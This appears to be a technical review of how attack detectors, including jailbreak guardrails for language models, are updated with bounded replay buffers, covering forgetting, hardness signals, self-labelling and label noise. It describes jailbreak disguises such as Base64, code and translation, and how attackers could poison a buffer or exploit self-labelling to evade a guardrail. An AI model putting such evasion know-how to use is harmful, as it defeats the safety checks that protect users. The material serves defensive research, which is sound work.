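# Bounded replay buffers for updating attack detectors: forgetting, over-fitting and poisoning

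## Detectors, changing attacks and the replay loop

An attack detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to label an input as an attack or as benign. The input can be a program file, a record of network traffic, a video that may be a deepfake, or a prompt that may be a jailbreak, meaning text written to get round a language model's safety training. A detector that screens a language model's inputs or outputs is also called a guardrail. All these detectors become less accurate when attackers change what they send.

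One remedy is to store a fixed number of recent examples that the detector got wrong or barely got right, and to retrain on them at every update. This store is a kind of bounded replay buffer, and it limits the computation each update needs. However, the updated detector can forget older attacks or over-fit to unusual inputs. An attacker who gets examples into the store can also poison it, corrupting the training so that the detector fails as the attacker wishes.

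### Why a detector goes out of date

Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs a detector receives, or in how inputs relate to labels. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*). In malware it is fast. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) counted the malware families in a standard collection of Windows programs from 2018. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared again in February, along with 425 new ones.

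Jailbreaks change in both form and content. An attacker may disguise an old request, for example by rewriting a harmful question in classical Chinese, or ask plainly for help with something the guardrail never trained on, such as gambling. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of change in attacks on the guardrail of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. The version that went into production on 30 March 2026 caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of the benign ones. Ming and colleagues chose these threats because the guardrail was failing on them, so the figures don't represent its average performance.

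Disguising a harmful request can make it much harder to detect. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain English, 50% inside a template that splits the request into pieces, 20% inside program code and 12% in Base64, a simple text encoding. The test was small, and it measured the effect of unfamiliar disguises, not changes in attacks over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked a fixed jailbreak detector over time and found that it missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

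Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts changes but the correct label for any given prompt does not. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, but less so for newly regulated content, which Ming and colleagues list among the gaps in existing guardrails. A new rule can forbid text that was previously acceptable, making its stored label wrong.

### Two simple remedies

Fine-tuning updates a stale detector by continuing to train its current parameters on new attacks. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the error on the examples it is given. The same parameters also hold what the detector learned about older attacks, so training can undo that learning if the examples include no older attacks. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier data caused by training on later data. *SEED* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes forgetting in terms of two properties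 that a detector needs at once: stability, which is keeping what it learned earlier, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. Forgetting occurs when the balance shifts too far towards plasticity.

The problem predates modern deep learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on sums that involve a two. After a single round on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. They then imitated a 1959 study of human memory that used two lists of paired items. The network learned both lists when it trained on them together, but when it trained on one after the other, the second list almost completely erased the first. Roger Ratcliff found similar results in 1990 with other networks and tasks, and French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in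 connectionist networks* (1999) credits these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention. Replay mixes old examples into new training because networks forget much less when they learn both together than when they learn them in turn.

How much a detector forgets depends a good deal on the set-up. On Windows malware, Rahman and colleagues compared a classifier trained each month on new data only with one retrained on everything so far. Average accuracy over all the months was 93.1% for the first and 96.4% for the second. On Android malware, with yearly updates, the figures were 94.4% and 97.3%. An average can hide the near-total loss of a few malware families, but gaps of about three points don't seem catastrophic. The network-intrusion detector in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris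 and colleagues, 2026) lost nearly everything when it was fine-tuned in sequence, but it had to learn entirely new classes at each step. When Yang and colleagues changed only a small part of a guardrail's parameters at each update, its score on ordinary prompts moved by no more than 0.4 points.

Malware detectors need to remember attacks that nobody uses any more, because they can return. *SEED* notes that malware families and their features persist and reappear, even if individual samples soon become obsolete. An attacker can also bring old malware back on purpose. In what Rahman and colleagues call a retrograde malware attack, the attacker waits until incremental updates have weakened the detector's ability to recognise an old strain, then sends it again, perhaps lightly modified.

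The other simple remedy is to keep everything and retrain on the full history at each update. This protects old knowledge well, and most studies use it as the standard against which they compare other methods. However, each update takes more computation than the last. If *n* new examples arrive between updates, the first update trains on *n* examples, the second on 2*n*, and *T* updates together on *n*·*T*(*T* + 1)/2. A year of weekly updates therefore processes 1,378 weeks' worth of examples, compared with 52 when training on new data alone. Piet and colleagues, who retrain weekly on all data so far, warn that this growth could become a problem over several years. Malware volumes are large from the start, with Rahman and colleagues citing an estimate of 450,000 new samples a day. Labels also cost money, and Ariffin and colleagues add that new attacks go undetected while a long retraining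 runs.

Full retraining is feasible for some detectors. Sangfor's guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and Ming and colleagues retrain it from its base model each round on all the data kept from every round. This takes about six hours on eight high-end GPUs and makes a bad round easy to discard. But they also thin out each new batch to slow the growth of the training set.

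Detectors can also be retrained less often to save resources. In 400 experiments on malware classifiers, Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that classifiers retrained only when a statistical test detected drift were nearly as accurate as those retrained at fixed intervals. The choice of training data for each update remains open.

### Replay buffers and review windows

A replay buffer is a store of past labelled examples that the developer mixes into later training. It is bounded when its capacity is fixed. The hope is that training on a modest sample of past data will work about as well as training on all of it, and sometimes it does. On Android malware, Rahman and colleagues came within 0.4 points of full retraining with 50,000 training samples instead of 680,000. But on their Windows data, two older replay methods borrowed from computer vision scored between 70% and 81%, well below the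 93.1% achieved without replay.

A review window is a bounded replay buffer that holds only the most recent hard cases, which are examples that the current detector misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. It concentrates training on present mistakes, which helps plasticity, rather than representing the past for stability as a general replay buffer does. Because old examples leave the window, it may give a detector very little protection against forgetting an attack from last year.

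Research systems store past examples in quite different ways, and the difference matters when reading their results.

| Study | Detector | What it keeps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts | All inputs so far | None |
| Ming and colleagues | Guardrail | All hard examples and some easy ones, from every round | None; 50–70% of each new batch stays |
| Rahman and colleagues | Malware | All samples so far, from which each update draws typical and unusual ones | On the number replayed, not the number stored |
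| Ariffin and colleagues | Network intrusions | A random 1%, 5% or 10% of each class, benign traffic included | A percentage per class |

None of these is a review window. The guardrail of Ming and colleagues comes closest because it prioritizes hard examples, but it never discards an example it has stored.

### One pass through the loop

A single input takes the following route through a system with a review window.

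1. The input arrives: a user sends a prompt, or a mail server receives a file.
2. The detector computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. Above the threshold the system blocks the input or raises an alert. A score close to the threshold means low confidence.
3. The input receives a label. An analyst may supply it, or other security tools may, and often it comes days later. The detector's own verdict can also serve as the label, which is self-labelling; then a confident mistake goes into the records as the truth.
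4. The admission rule determines whether the labelled example enters the buffer. In a review window it admits hard cases only.
5. If the buffer is full, the eviction rule determines which stored example leaves. The simplest rule removes the oldest.
6. At the next update, the developer trains the detector on the stored examples, usually mixed with others. The mixture may include an anchor set: a fixed, vetted set of ordinary examples that goes into every update and that new traffic cannot change.
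7. The developer tests the new detector on recent and on older attacks, and releases it or keeps the old one.

After a release, the loop starts again with a different detector, which changes which examples count as hard. An attack that was hard to detect in March may score 0.99 in April, and from then on no new examples of it enter the buffer. Errors also carry over from one round to the next. A wrong label from step 3 affects the training in step 6, which changes the scores in step 2 and therefore which examples count as hard the following week.

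### A running example

An invented deployment gives the loop some numbers. None of them comes from a real system.

A detector receives 100,000 inputs a week, of which 100 are attacks and 99,900 are benign. Each week, 100 hard cases enter the buffer, 50 of them attacks and 50 benign. The buffer holds up to 1,000 cases, and the developer updates the detector once a week.

The buffer is full after ten weeks. After that, every new case replaces an old one, and if it always replaces the oldest, each case stays for ten weeks. In a year the detector receives 5.2 million inputs, 5,200 of them attacks, and the buffer never holds more than 1,000 examples.

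The mix of inputs in the buffer also differs from that in the traffic. Attacks make up one in a thousand inputs in the traffic but half of those in the buffer, because the buffer takes in half of each week's attacks and only about one in two thousand benign inputs. If a detector trained on the buffer alone, half of its training examples would be attacks, and nearly all the benign ones would look suspicious.

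### How to measure an update

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that in malware detection, a miss can lead to lost data and disabled systems, while false alarms lead users to ignore warnings.

The false negative rate is a share of attacks and the false positive rate is a share of benign inputs, so equal percentages can mean very different numbers of errors. In the running example, a false negative rate of 5% means five missed attacks a week. A false positive rate of 1% means 999 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.1% means about 100, more than the 95 attacks the detector catches. This is why Piet and colleagues report detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%. Lowering the detection threshold trades missed attacks for false alarms,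 so a false negative rate is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Forgetting needs a measure that looks back. Let $A_k(t)$ be the detector's accuracy on a fixed test set of attack family $k$ after update $t$, in other words the share of those attacks that it flags. Forgetting on family $k$ is the best earlier accuracy minus the present accuracy:

$$F_k(t) = \max_{s<t} A_k(s) - A_k(t)$$

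If a detector once caught 95% of an attack family and now catches 80%, its forgetting is 15 percentage points. Ariffin and colleagues calculate this drop for each earlier task, count any improvement as zero and average the results. The average can hide one badly forgotten family among many that are fine. The test set also has to be stored, because the running example has only 100 attacks a week. A family might contribute five of them, and then a single miss would move its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

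Low forgetting doesn't prove that an update was good. A detector that flags every input shows no forgetting, so the measure is only meaningful alongside the false positive rate. A detector that never changes shows none either, which is why Ariffin and colleagues also report intransigence, the amount by which the updated detector falls short of one trained on all the data at once.

A forgetting score of zero can hide new misses. Suppose a detector catches 90 of a family's 100 test attacks both before and after an update, but five of the 90 are different. Forgetting is zero because the total is unchanged, but the new version misses five attacks that the old one caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression and found that it could affect 3–6% of previously detected malware even with measures against forgetting in place. Finding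 it requires comparing the old and new detectors' results on each example.

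## How hard cases are selected and labelled

An admission rule needs a measure of how hard each input was for the current detector. Developers can choose among several measures, and each misses a different kind of mistake. Most also rely on the input's label, which may be late, wrong or missing.

### Signals of hardness

Let $p(x)$ be the detector's score for input $x$, read as the probability that $x$ is an attack. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict $\hat{y}$ is "attack" if $p(x)$ is at least 0.5 and "benign" otherwise. The simplest signal is misclassification, meaning that the verdict differs from the label $y$:

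$$\hat{y}(x) \neq y$$

This ignores how close the score was to the threshold. An attack that scores 0.51 counts as easy, although a slight change of wording might lower its score below the threshold.

The loss, which is the error that training lowers, also captures the size of a mistake. The usual formula is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the detector gives to the label: $p(x)$ for an attack and $1 - p(x)$ for a benign input. An attack that scores 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, and one that scores 0.02 has a loss of 3.91. This ranking helps when there are more mistakes than places in the buffer. But loss and misclassification both need a label, and a wrong label makes a correct verdict look like a bad mistake.

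Confidence needs no label. It is the probability that the detector gives to its own verdict:

$$c(x) = \max(p(x),\, 1 - p(x))$$

An example counts as hard if $c(x)$ is below some cutoff, such as 0.8. The rule finds borderline inputs and misses every confident mistake.

A single run can also look confident by luck. Developers can run the detector $T$ times with some randomness switched on, or train several copies, and measure how much the scores vary:

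$$v(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_t(x) - \bar{p}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{p}(x)$ is the average score. The hardness rule that Ming and colleagues use in Sangfor's guardrail combines repeated runs with confidence. Measuring disagreement takes $T$ times the computation, and it misses any error that all the runs share, which will probably be many if the copies were trained on the same data.

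Distance from the training data depends on the input and not on the verdict. A network turns each input into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called an embedding, in which similar inputs lie close together. One common measure, which Ming and colleagues use to look for new kinds of harmful request, is the average distance to the $k$ nearest training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_k(x)}\left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\right)$$

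Distance from the training data can identify an unusual input even when the detector classifies it with high confidence. However, it misses attacks that resemble ordinary training data, and it flags harmless new inputs, such as questions about a product released last week.

Four invented inputs show how the signals differ.

| Input | Score | Label | Misclassified | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
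| Familiar attack | 0.97 | Attack | No | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Disguised attack | 0.55 | Attack | No | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| New kind of attack | 0.02 | Attack | Yes | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| Benign input, wrongly labelled | 0.02 | Attack | Yes | 3.91 | 0.98 |

A rule based on confidence would store only the disguised attack. A rule that stores the highest losses would store both the new attack, which the detector badly needs, and the wrongly labelled input, which would do harm, because their numbers are identical.

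### New attack, wrong label or oddity

A correctly labelled input can also have a high loss because it is unlike anything else the detector will receive. Training on it does little to improve the detector's performance on other inputs.

Mislabelled examples are hard to tell apart from unusual ones with correct labels. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network classified a training image correctly and then got it wrong the next time it came up. This is forgetting within one training run, on unchanging data. They then gave random labels to 20% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The network forgot the mislabelled images most often, and it later forgot every one that it learned. It forgot the same images much less when they had their original labels. However, correctly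 labelled images with unusual features were also among the most forgotten, so a high count is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

Unusual and borderline examples can harm training even when nobody has deliberately mislabelled them. In *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination*, Hurtado, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2022) compared ways of filling a very small replay buffer, with five images per class. Storing the images with the highest loss gave lower accuracy than storing random ones in all nine combinations of three image collections and three training lengths. On CIFAR-100, with ten passes over the data, accuracy was 11.1% with the highest-loss images and 15.6% with random ones. These buffers had to represent old classes rather than correct current mistakes, but the result still counts against using loss alone to decide which examples to store.

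Hurtado and colleagues propose checking whether an example's neighbours have the same label. For the $N$ nearest neighbours in the embedding, with labels $y_i$, the agreement is

$$H(x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y = y_i]$$

which is simply the share of neighbours whose label matches. They discard examples with low agreement and choose at random from the rest. This beat random storage in all nine combinations. An attack detector would pay a price for it, though. The first examples of a new attack in ordinary language may have mostly benign neighbours, and the rule would throw them out along with the labelling errors.

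Wrong labels are especially harmful in a buffer because each update trains on them again. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with replay and found that accuracy on the first task fell sharply as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 60%. Their remedy puts incoming examples into a temporary store. When that store is full, a filter selects the examples that closely resemble many others with the same label and moves only those to the long-term buffer. The network learns general features from all the inputs without using their labels, and learns to classify only from the filtered buffer.

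### Using forgetting to find wrong labels

Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples first, so a high loss early in training is a fairly good sign of a wrong label. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be With You*, explain why this sign fades under replay. The network fits new examples quickly because it builds on what it already knows. Repeated training on a small buffer also lowers the loss on wrongly labelled examples, until it looks the same as the loss on correctly labelled ones.

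Their method, Alternate Experience Replay, makes the network forget on purpose:

1. For one pass over the data, the network trains on new and stored examples together. The buffer stays unchanged.
2. For the next pass, it trains on new examples only. The loss on mislabelled stored examples rises steeply, while the loss on correctly labelled ones stays low.
3. During this second pass, the method updates the buffer, using the loss to choose which examples enter and leave.
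4. The network then returns to the parameters it had before the second pass, which undoes the forgetting.

Only the quarter of new examples with the lowest loss can enter the buffer. Among stored examples from the current task, the buffer is most likely to drop those with a high loss, since they may have wrong labels. For earlier tasks, it is most likely to drop low-loss examples, so that the difficult ones remain.

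On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels corrupted, the basic replay method reached 11.7% accuracy. Admitting only low-loss examples raised this to 20.0%, alternating replay and forgetting to 24.2%, and the replacement rule to 26.3%. A rival method that Millunzi and colleagues had adapted reached 27.2%, but adding a final clean-up stage raised their own method to 34.8%. The experiments used images and recordings of human movement, and some of the noise levels were far above what a competent labelling team should produce.

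A review window could not adopt the method unchanged, because the admission step excludes the three quarters of new examples with the highest loss, and a review window draws its cases from those. An attack that the detector confidently missed would be among the first excluded. The method also assumes that networks forget wrong labels quickly and retain rare or complex examples for longer. Toneva and colleagues found unusual images among the most forgotten too, so the two probably differ only in degree. It might be safer to apply the forgetting pass to cases already in the window and send those with the steepest rise in loss back to an analyst.

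Later methods use more evidence than the loss on one example. *ErrorEraser* (2025) finds probable label errors by estimating how densely the data cluster, then removes what the model learned from them. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses an example's neighbourhood when choosing what to replay, because a rise in a single loss is ambiguous when labels may be wrong. This improved three replay methods on two datasets at moderate and high label noise, but with cleaner labels the benefit depended on the replay method. Both approaches may have difficulty with new attacks, because the first few examples have hardly any neighbours.

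### Where labels come from

Analysts can usually give the best labels, but they are slow and need a clear definition. When Piet and colleagues built their jailbreak dataset, they reviewed 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had classed as jailbreaks. Only about a third met their definition, which required wording that works with any harmful request. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose. Ming and colleagues report that a fully manual update at Sangfor took 40 to 90 hours per threat. People now spend about two hours confirming each threat and preparing examples of it, and software generates and checks the rest of the training data. The company retains the human step to keep the evidence clean.

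Another option is to delay adding new samples to the replay buffer. *SEED* waits 1, 3 or 11 months because the label of a malware file often changes as more is learned about it, and replaying a wrong label repeatedly amplifies its effect, as Kim and colleagues found with images. Delay suits a review window less well. In the running example, a case stays in the buffer for ten weeks, so with an 11-month delay the "recent" cases would all be about a year old.

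A stronger model can label inputs quickly and cheaply, but it too can miss attacks. Ming and colleagues criticise Lattice, an earlier adaptive guardrail, for relying on an external classifier to find gaps in its coverage, because any attack that the classifier also misses goes undetected.

Piet and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing what a prompt does. Their active monitor starts with prompts that drew a harmful response from the language model. Another model separates the jailbreak wording from the harmful request, and the monitor combines that wording with ten other harmful requests. If the responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 1% of benign prompts and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output. Piet and colleagues think this false positive rate may be too high for labelling training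 data automatically, and suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts.

The cheapest labels come from the detector itself. They are free and immediate, and they change what the hardness signals mean.

### Why a confident miss stays hidden

Under self-labelling, the label $y$ is the verdict $\hat{y}$. The two can never differ, so misclassification disappears as a signal. The loss becomes

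$$\ell(x, \hat{y}) = -\ln c(x)$$

which only repeats the confidence and can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In the table of invented inputs, the new kind of attack scored 0.02. With the correct label its loss was 3.91. With the detector's own label, "benign", its loss is 0.02, lower than that of the familiar attack. A review window would pass it over as one of the easiest benign inputs of the week.

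Human labelling doesn't catch the attacks that a detector confidently missed if analysts check only the inputs that it flagged or was unsure about. Suppose the detector in the running example misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign inputs. The five missed attacks are among about 99,800 inputs that raised no alarm. An analyst who checks 1,000 of these at random each week will find a missed attack about once every 20 weeks. A confident miss becomes a known hard case only if something outside the detector identifies it, such as a later malware verdict, a behavioural test or a complaint. Ming and colleagues report that new categories of harm surface mainly through customers, for example when a bank notices gambling requests that the guardrail let through.

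Selecting by low confidence creates a different problem, because it favours the cases whose self-labels are least reliable. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a verdict with confidence $c$ is wrong with probability $1 - c$. If a review window admits self-labelled cases with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8, between 20% and 50% of their labels will then be wrong.

### Self-labelling on ten months of jailbreaks

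*JailbreaksOverTime* is the most direct test of self-labelling on jailbreaks. The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 jailbreaks come from internet forums and similar sites. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 using 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them. For each day, they drew ten templates, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired each draw with a different harmful request.

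The detector is a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters, first trained on one month of human-labelled data. After that, each week's detector labels the following week's prompts, and a new detector trains on all the data so far. The main baselines are retraining on human labels and the fixed detector whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period for different amounts of initial human-labelled data.

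| Initial data | Retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

After a month of human-labelled data, the detector's own labels worked as well as human ones. Retraining monthly caught 99.7% of attacks in the final month, the same as retraining weekly. After only one week of human labels, self-labelling was much less useful, and it got worse as the gaps between updates grew. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of attacks with weekly updates and 96.3% with updates every two months, slightly less than the 98.0% caught with no retraining.

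The quality of the initial detector mattered in other ways too. Piet and colleagues tried a smaller language model, and a version of the larger one in which only the final layer could change. When retrained with human labels, both caught at least 99.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With their own labels, the smaller model caught 94.6% and the final-layer version caught 95.6%, which was less than the 96.4% the latter caught without retraining.

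One further test comes close to a review window. To save computation, Piet and colleagues retrained on only the most uncertain examples, still with the detector's own labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, the results were:

| Share of data kept | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Most uncertain 50% | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain 25% | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain 10% | 96.8% |
| No retraining | 98.0% |

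Keeping only uncertain examples removed all the benefit of retraining. Piet and colleagues conclude that using all the data is important to prevent poisoning, by which they mean the detector's own wrong labels, not an attacker's work. This fits the arithmetic above. But they ran the test once, and the result without retraining varied by about two points between repeated runs, so it isn't clear that uncertain examples made the detector worse. They also didn't test a random half of the data, which would have separated the effect of choosing uncertain examples from the effect of having fewer examples. The result is weak evidence about a review window with human labels.

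The main finding, that self-labels match human labels, also has limits. About three quarters of the jailbreaks are drawn from the same 76 templates, so a detector that has learned a template will keep receiving it with new requests attached. This makes self-labelling easier than it would be if attackers rewrote their prompts each time. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to evade it. An attacker trying to evade it would look for prompts with low scores, and self-labelling would record every successful one as benign.

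Even without such an attacker, the detector did badly on unfamiliar methods. Piet and colleagues tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically and do not appear in the dataset. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts, while the active monitor caught 40% and 59%.

### A distance trigger for unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to notice jailbreaks that its training did not cover. It is a small guardrail, built on the 137-million-parameter language model GPT-2, and it updates itself only when an input lies far from its training data. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of a prompt, $\mu_c$ the average embedding of training class $c$ (safe or unsafe), and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the training embeddings vary. Then

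$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

The distance measure gives less weight to directions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot than to those in which they hardly vary. The trigger fires if the distance to the nearer class exceeds a threshold, which in the best-performing version is the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some plainly harmful. The trigger fired on 95.5% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 96.8% of the prompts that set it off were jailbreaks (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 96.1%. It outperformed three alternatives, including disagreement between repeated runs. The ten types may not have been entirely new to the model, however, because Yang and colleagues had trained it on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection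 to separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones.

Precision would also be far lower in real traffic. The reported figures imply that the trigger fired on about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, the running example would produce about 3,500 false triggers a week and at most 100 correct ones. Most of the unusual inputs would be harmless, and someone would have to label them before training.

The adaptation experiments skipped selection and labelling. Yang and colleagues updated the guardrail only with prompts they knew were unsafe and the trigger had already caught. They added these one at a time, and the guardrail reached its best detection rate on held-out prompts of the same type after a median of two updates. The number of updates ranged from 2 to 38, and prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu were among the slowest to learn. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed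 a median of four.

After the last update, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard. When all the parameters were updated instead of a small added set, AdaptiveGuard caught new attacks equally well, but its score on ordinary prompts was only 80%. Since every update example was an attack, the guardrail might also have learned to flag anything that looks strange, such as a harmless message in Base64, which a test on ordinary prompts would not reveal.

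Ming and colleagues later compared AdaptiveGuard with their own system on six threats from Sangfor's traffic. On two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation about physical harm, the trigger never fired, so the guardrail didn't adapt. Its F1 scores were 18.8% and 70.1%, while Sangfor's retrained guardrail reached about 99% on both. These prompts are harmful in content but ordinary in form. The trigger doesn't miss all such prompts, since it fired on gambling requests, which also look ordinary. On the four threats where it fired, it marked only 20–60% of the training examples as unusual. Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples anyway, and it reached F1 scores between 86% and 94%.

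Ming and colleagues try to cover this gap by measuring distance in meaning, using the nearest-neighbour formula above with $k = 10$ and a general-purpose text embedding. Their system clusters the distant conversations, and once a cluster has at least 30 members, people decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. In the running example, an attack that arrived five times a week would go unreviewed for at least six weeks.

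## How replayed examples change the detector

An update trains the detector on a mixture of new and stored examples. If $\lambda$ is the weight given to the stored ones, the training objective is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, $L_{\text{new}}$ for the average loss on labelled examples that arrived since the last update, and $L_{\text{replay}}$ for the average loss on the buffer. Each small training step uses a batch of examples, and developers usually set $\lambda$ by choosing the proportion of new and replayed examples in the batch. Fifty new examples and fifty replayed ones give $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 0$, the update is ordinary fine-tuning.

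A small amount of replay may prevent much of the forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it. With image classifiers, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that a large replay memory reduced forgetting but weakened the signal from new tasks.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the share of replay during the further training of language models by comparing the loss on replay data with the original model's loss. This method can only respond to forgetting that shows up in the replay data. That would be a serious gap with a review window, because the loss on ten weeks of recent cases may not show whether the detector has forgotten an attack from last year. For the same reason, a higher $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily make a detector with a review window more stable, since it may just shift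 training from this week's traffic to mistakes from the past quarter.

### When a new example undoes an old one

The gradient $g$ of an example's loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a short distance the other way. If the step uses only a new example and has size $\eta$, the loss on an old example changes by approximately

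$$\Delta \ell_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the inner product $g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is positive, the step helps both examples. If it is negative, learning the new example raises the loss on the old one. When the step also replays the old example, the change becomes

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-\lambda)\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2\right]$$

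The added term always lowers the old loss, and with a large enough $\lambda$ it outweighs the interference.

A toy detector scores a prompt on two features: whether it contains a role-play setup ($x_1$) and whether it contains a dangerous request ($x_2$). The score is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)})$, and both weights start at 1. An old attack has both features and scores 0.88. The new hard case is a harmless role-play that scores 0.73, which is a false alarm.

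For this detector the gradient is $(p - y)\,x$, where $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. The new example's gradient is therefore (0.73, 0) and the old one's is (−0.12, −0.12). Their inner product is about −0.09, so the two interfere. Ten steps of size 1 give these results:

| Training | Harmless role-play | Old attack | Role-play weight | Danger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
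| New example only | 0.11 | 0.25 | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Both, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.79 | −0.62 | 1.96 |

Without replay, the detector corrects the false alarm by treating role-play as a sign that a prompt is harmless, and then misses the old attack. With replay, it learns to rely on the dangerous request and classifies both examples correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The new example has a smaller margin, though, because it gets only half the weight.

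Even with replay, the old attack's score fell to 0.78 over the first seven steps before it began to recover. An example that the detector classifies well has a small gradient, so replaying it has little effect until the detector starts to forget it. On the first step, $\lambda$ would have had to exceed 0.75 to keep the loss on the old attack from rising.

Most old attacks are not in the buffer, so replay can protect them only indirectly. Replaying a stored example $r$ helps another old example $o$ if $g_r \cdot g_o$ is positive, as is likely when $r$ and $o$ are variants of the same jailbreak. If the product is negative, replaying $r$ makes the detector worse on $o$.

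### How often training reuses a stored case

Suppose each weekly update in the running example takes 200 steps and replays 50 stored cases per step. That makes 10,000 uses across 1,000 stored cases, or 10 per case on average. Each case stays in the buffer for ten weeks, so training uses it about 100 times.

If the other 50 examples in each batch are a random sample of the week's 100,000 inputs, training uses one input in ten, and each of those only once. A stored case is repeated 100 times while it is in the buffer, so it has as much weight as 100 ordinary inputs from that sample. This helps the detector learn a rare attack, but it also makes the case easier to memorise, and if the label is wrong, the detector trains on the error 100 times.

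Enlarging the buffer doesn't change the total. With $S$ steps per update, $b$ replayed cases per step, a capacity of $M$ cases and $a$ new cases a week, the number of uses is

$$\frac{S\,b}{M} \times \frac{M}{a} = \frac{S\,b}{a}$$

A buffer of 2,000 cases would halve the number of times each update uses a case but double the time the case stays in the buffer, so its total number of uses would not change. To reduce repetition, a developer has to replay fewer cases or admit more new ones. Cases admitted while the buffer is filling up are used more times in total. The first week's 100 cases are the only ones in the buffer at the first update, which uses each of them 100 times, and each is used about 293 times over its ten weeks there.

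### Uniform replay and replay of the most harmed examples

Uniform replay gives every stored example the same chance of selection. At each step, the program draws a small random sample from the buffer, adds it to the new batch and trains the detector on the combined set. Some of that training is wasted on examples that the detector wouldn't forget even if it trained only on the new data.

Maximally interfered retrieval chooses the examples that the coming update would harm most. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, describe the procedure for each new batch:

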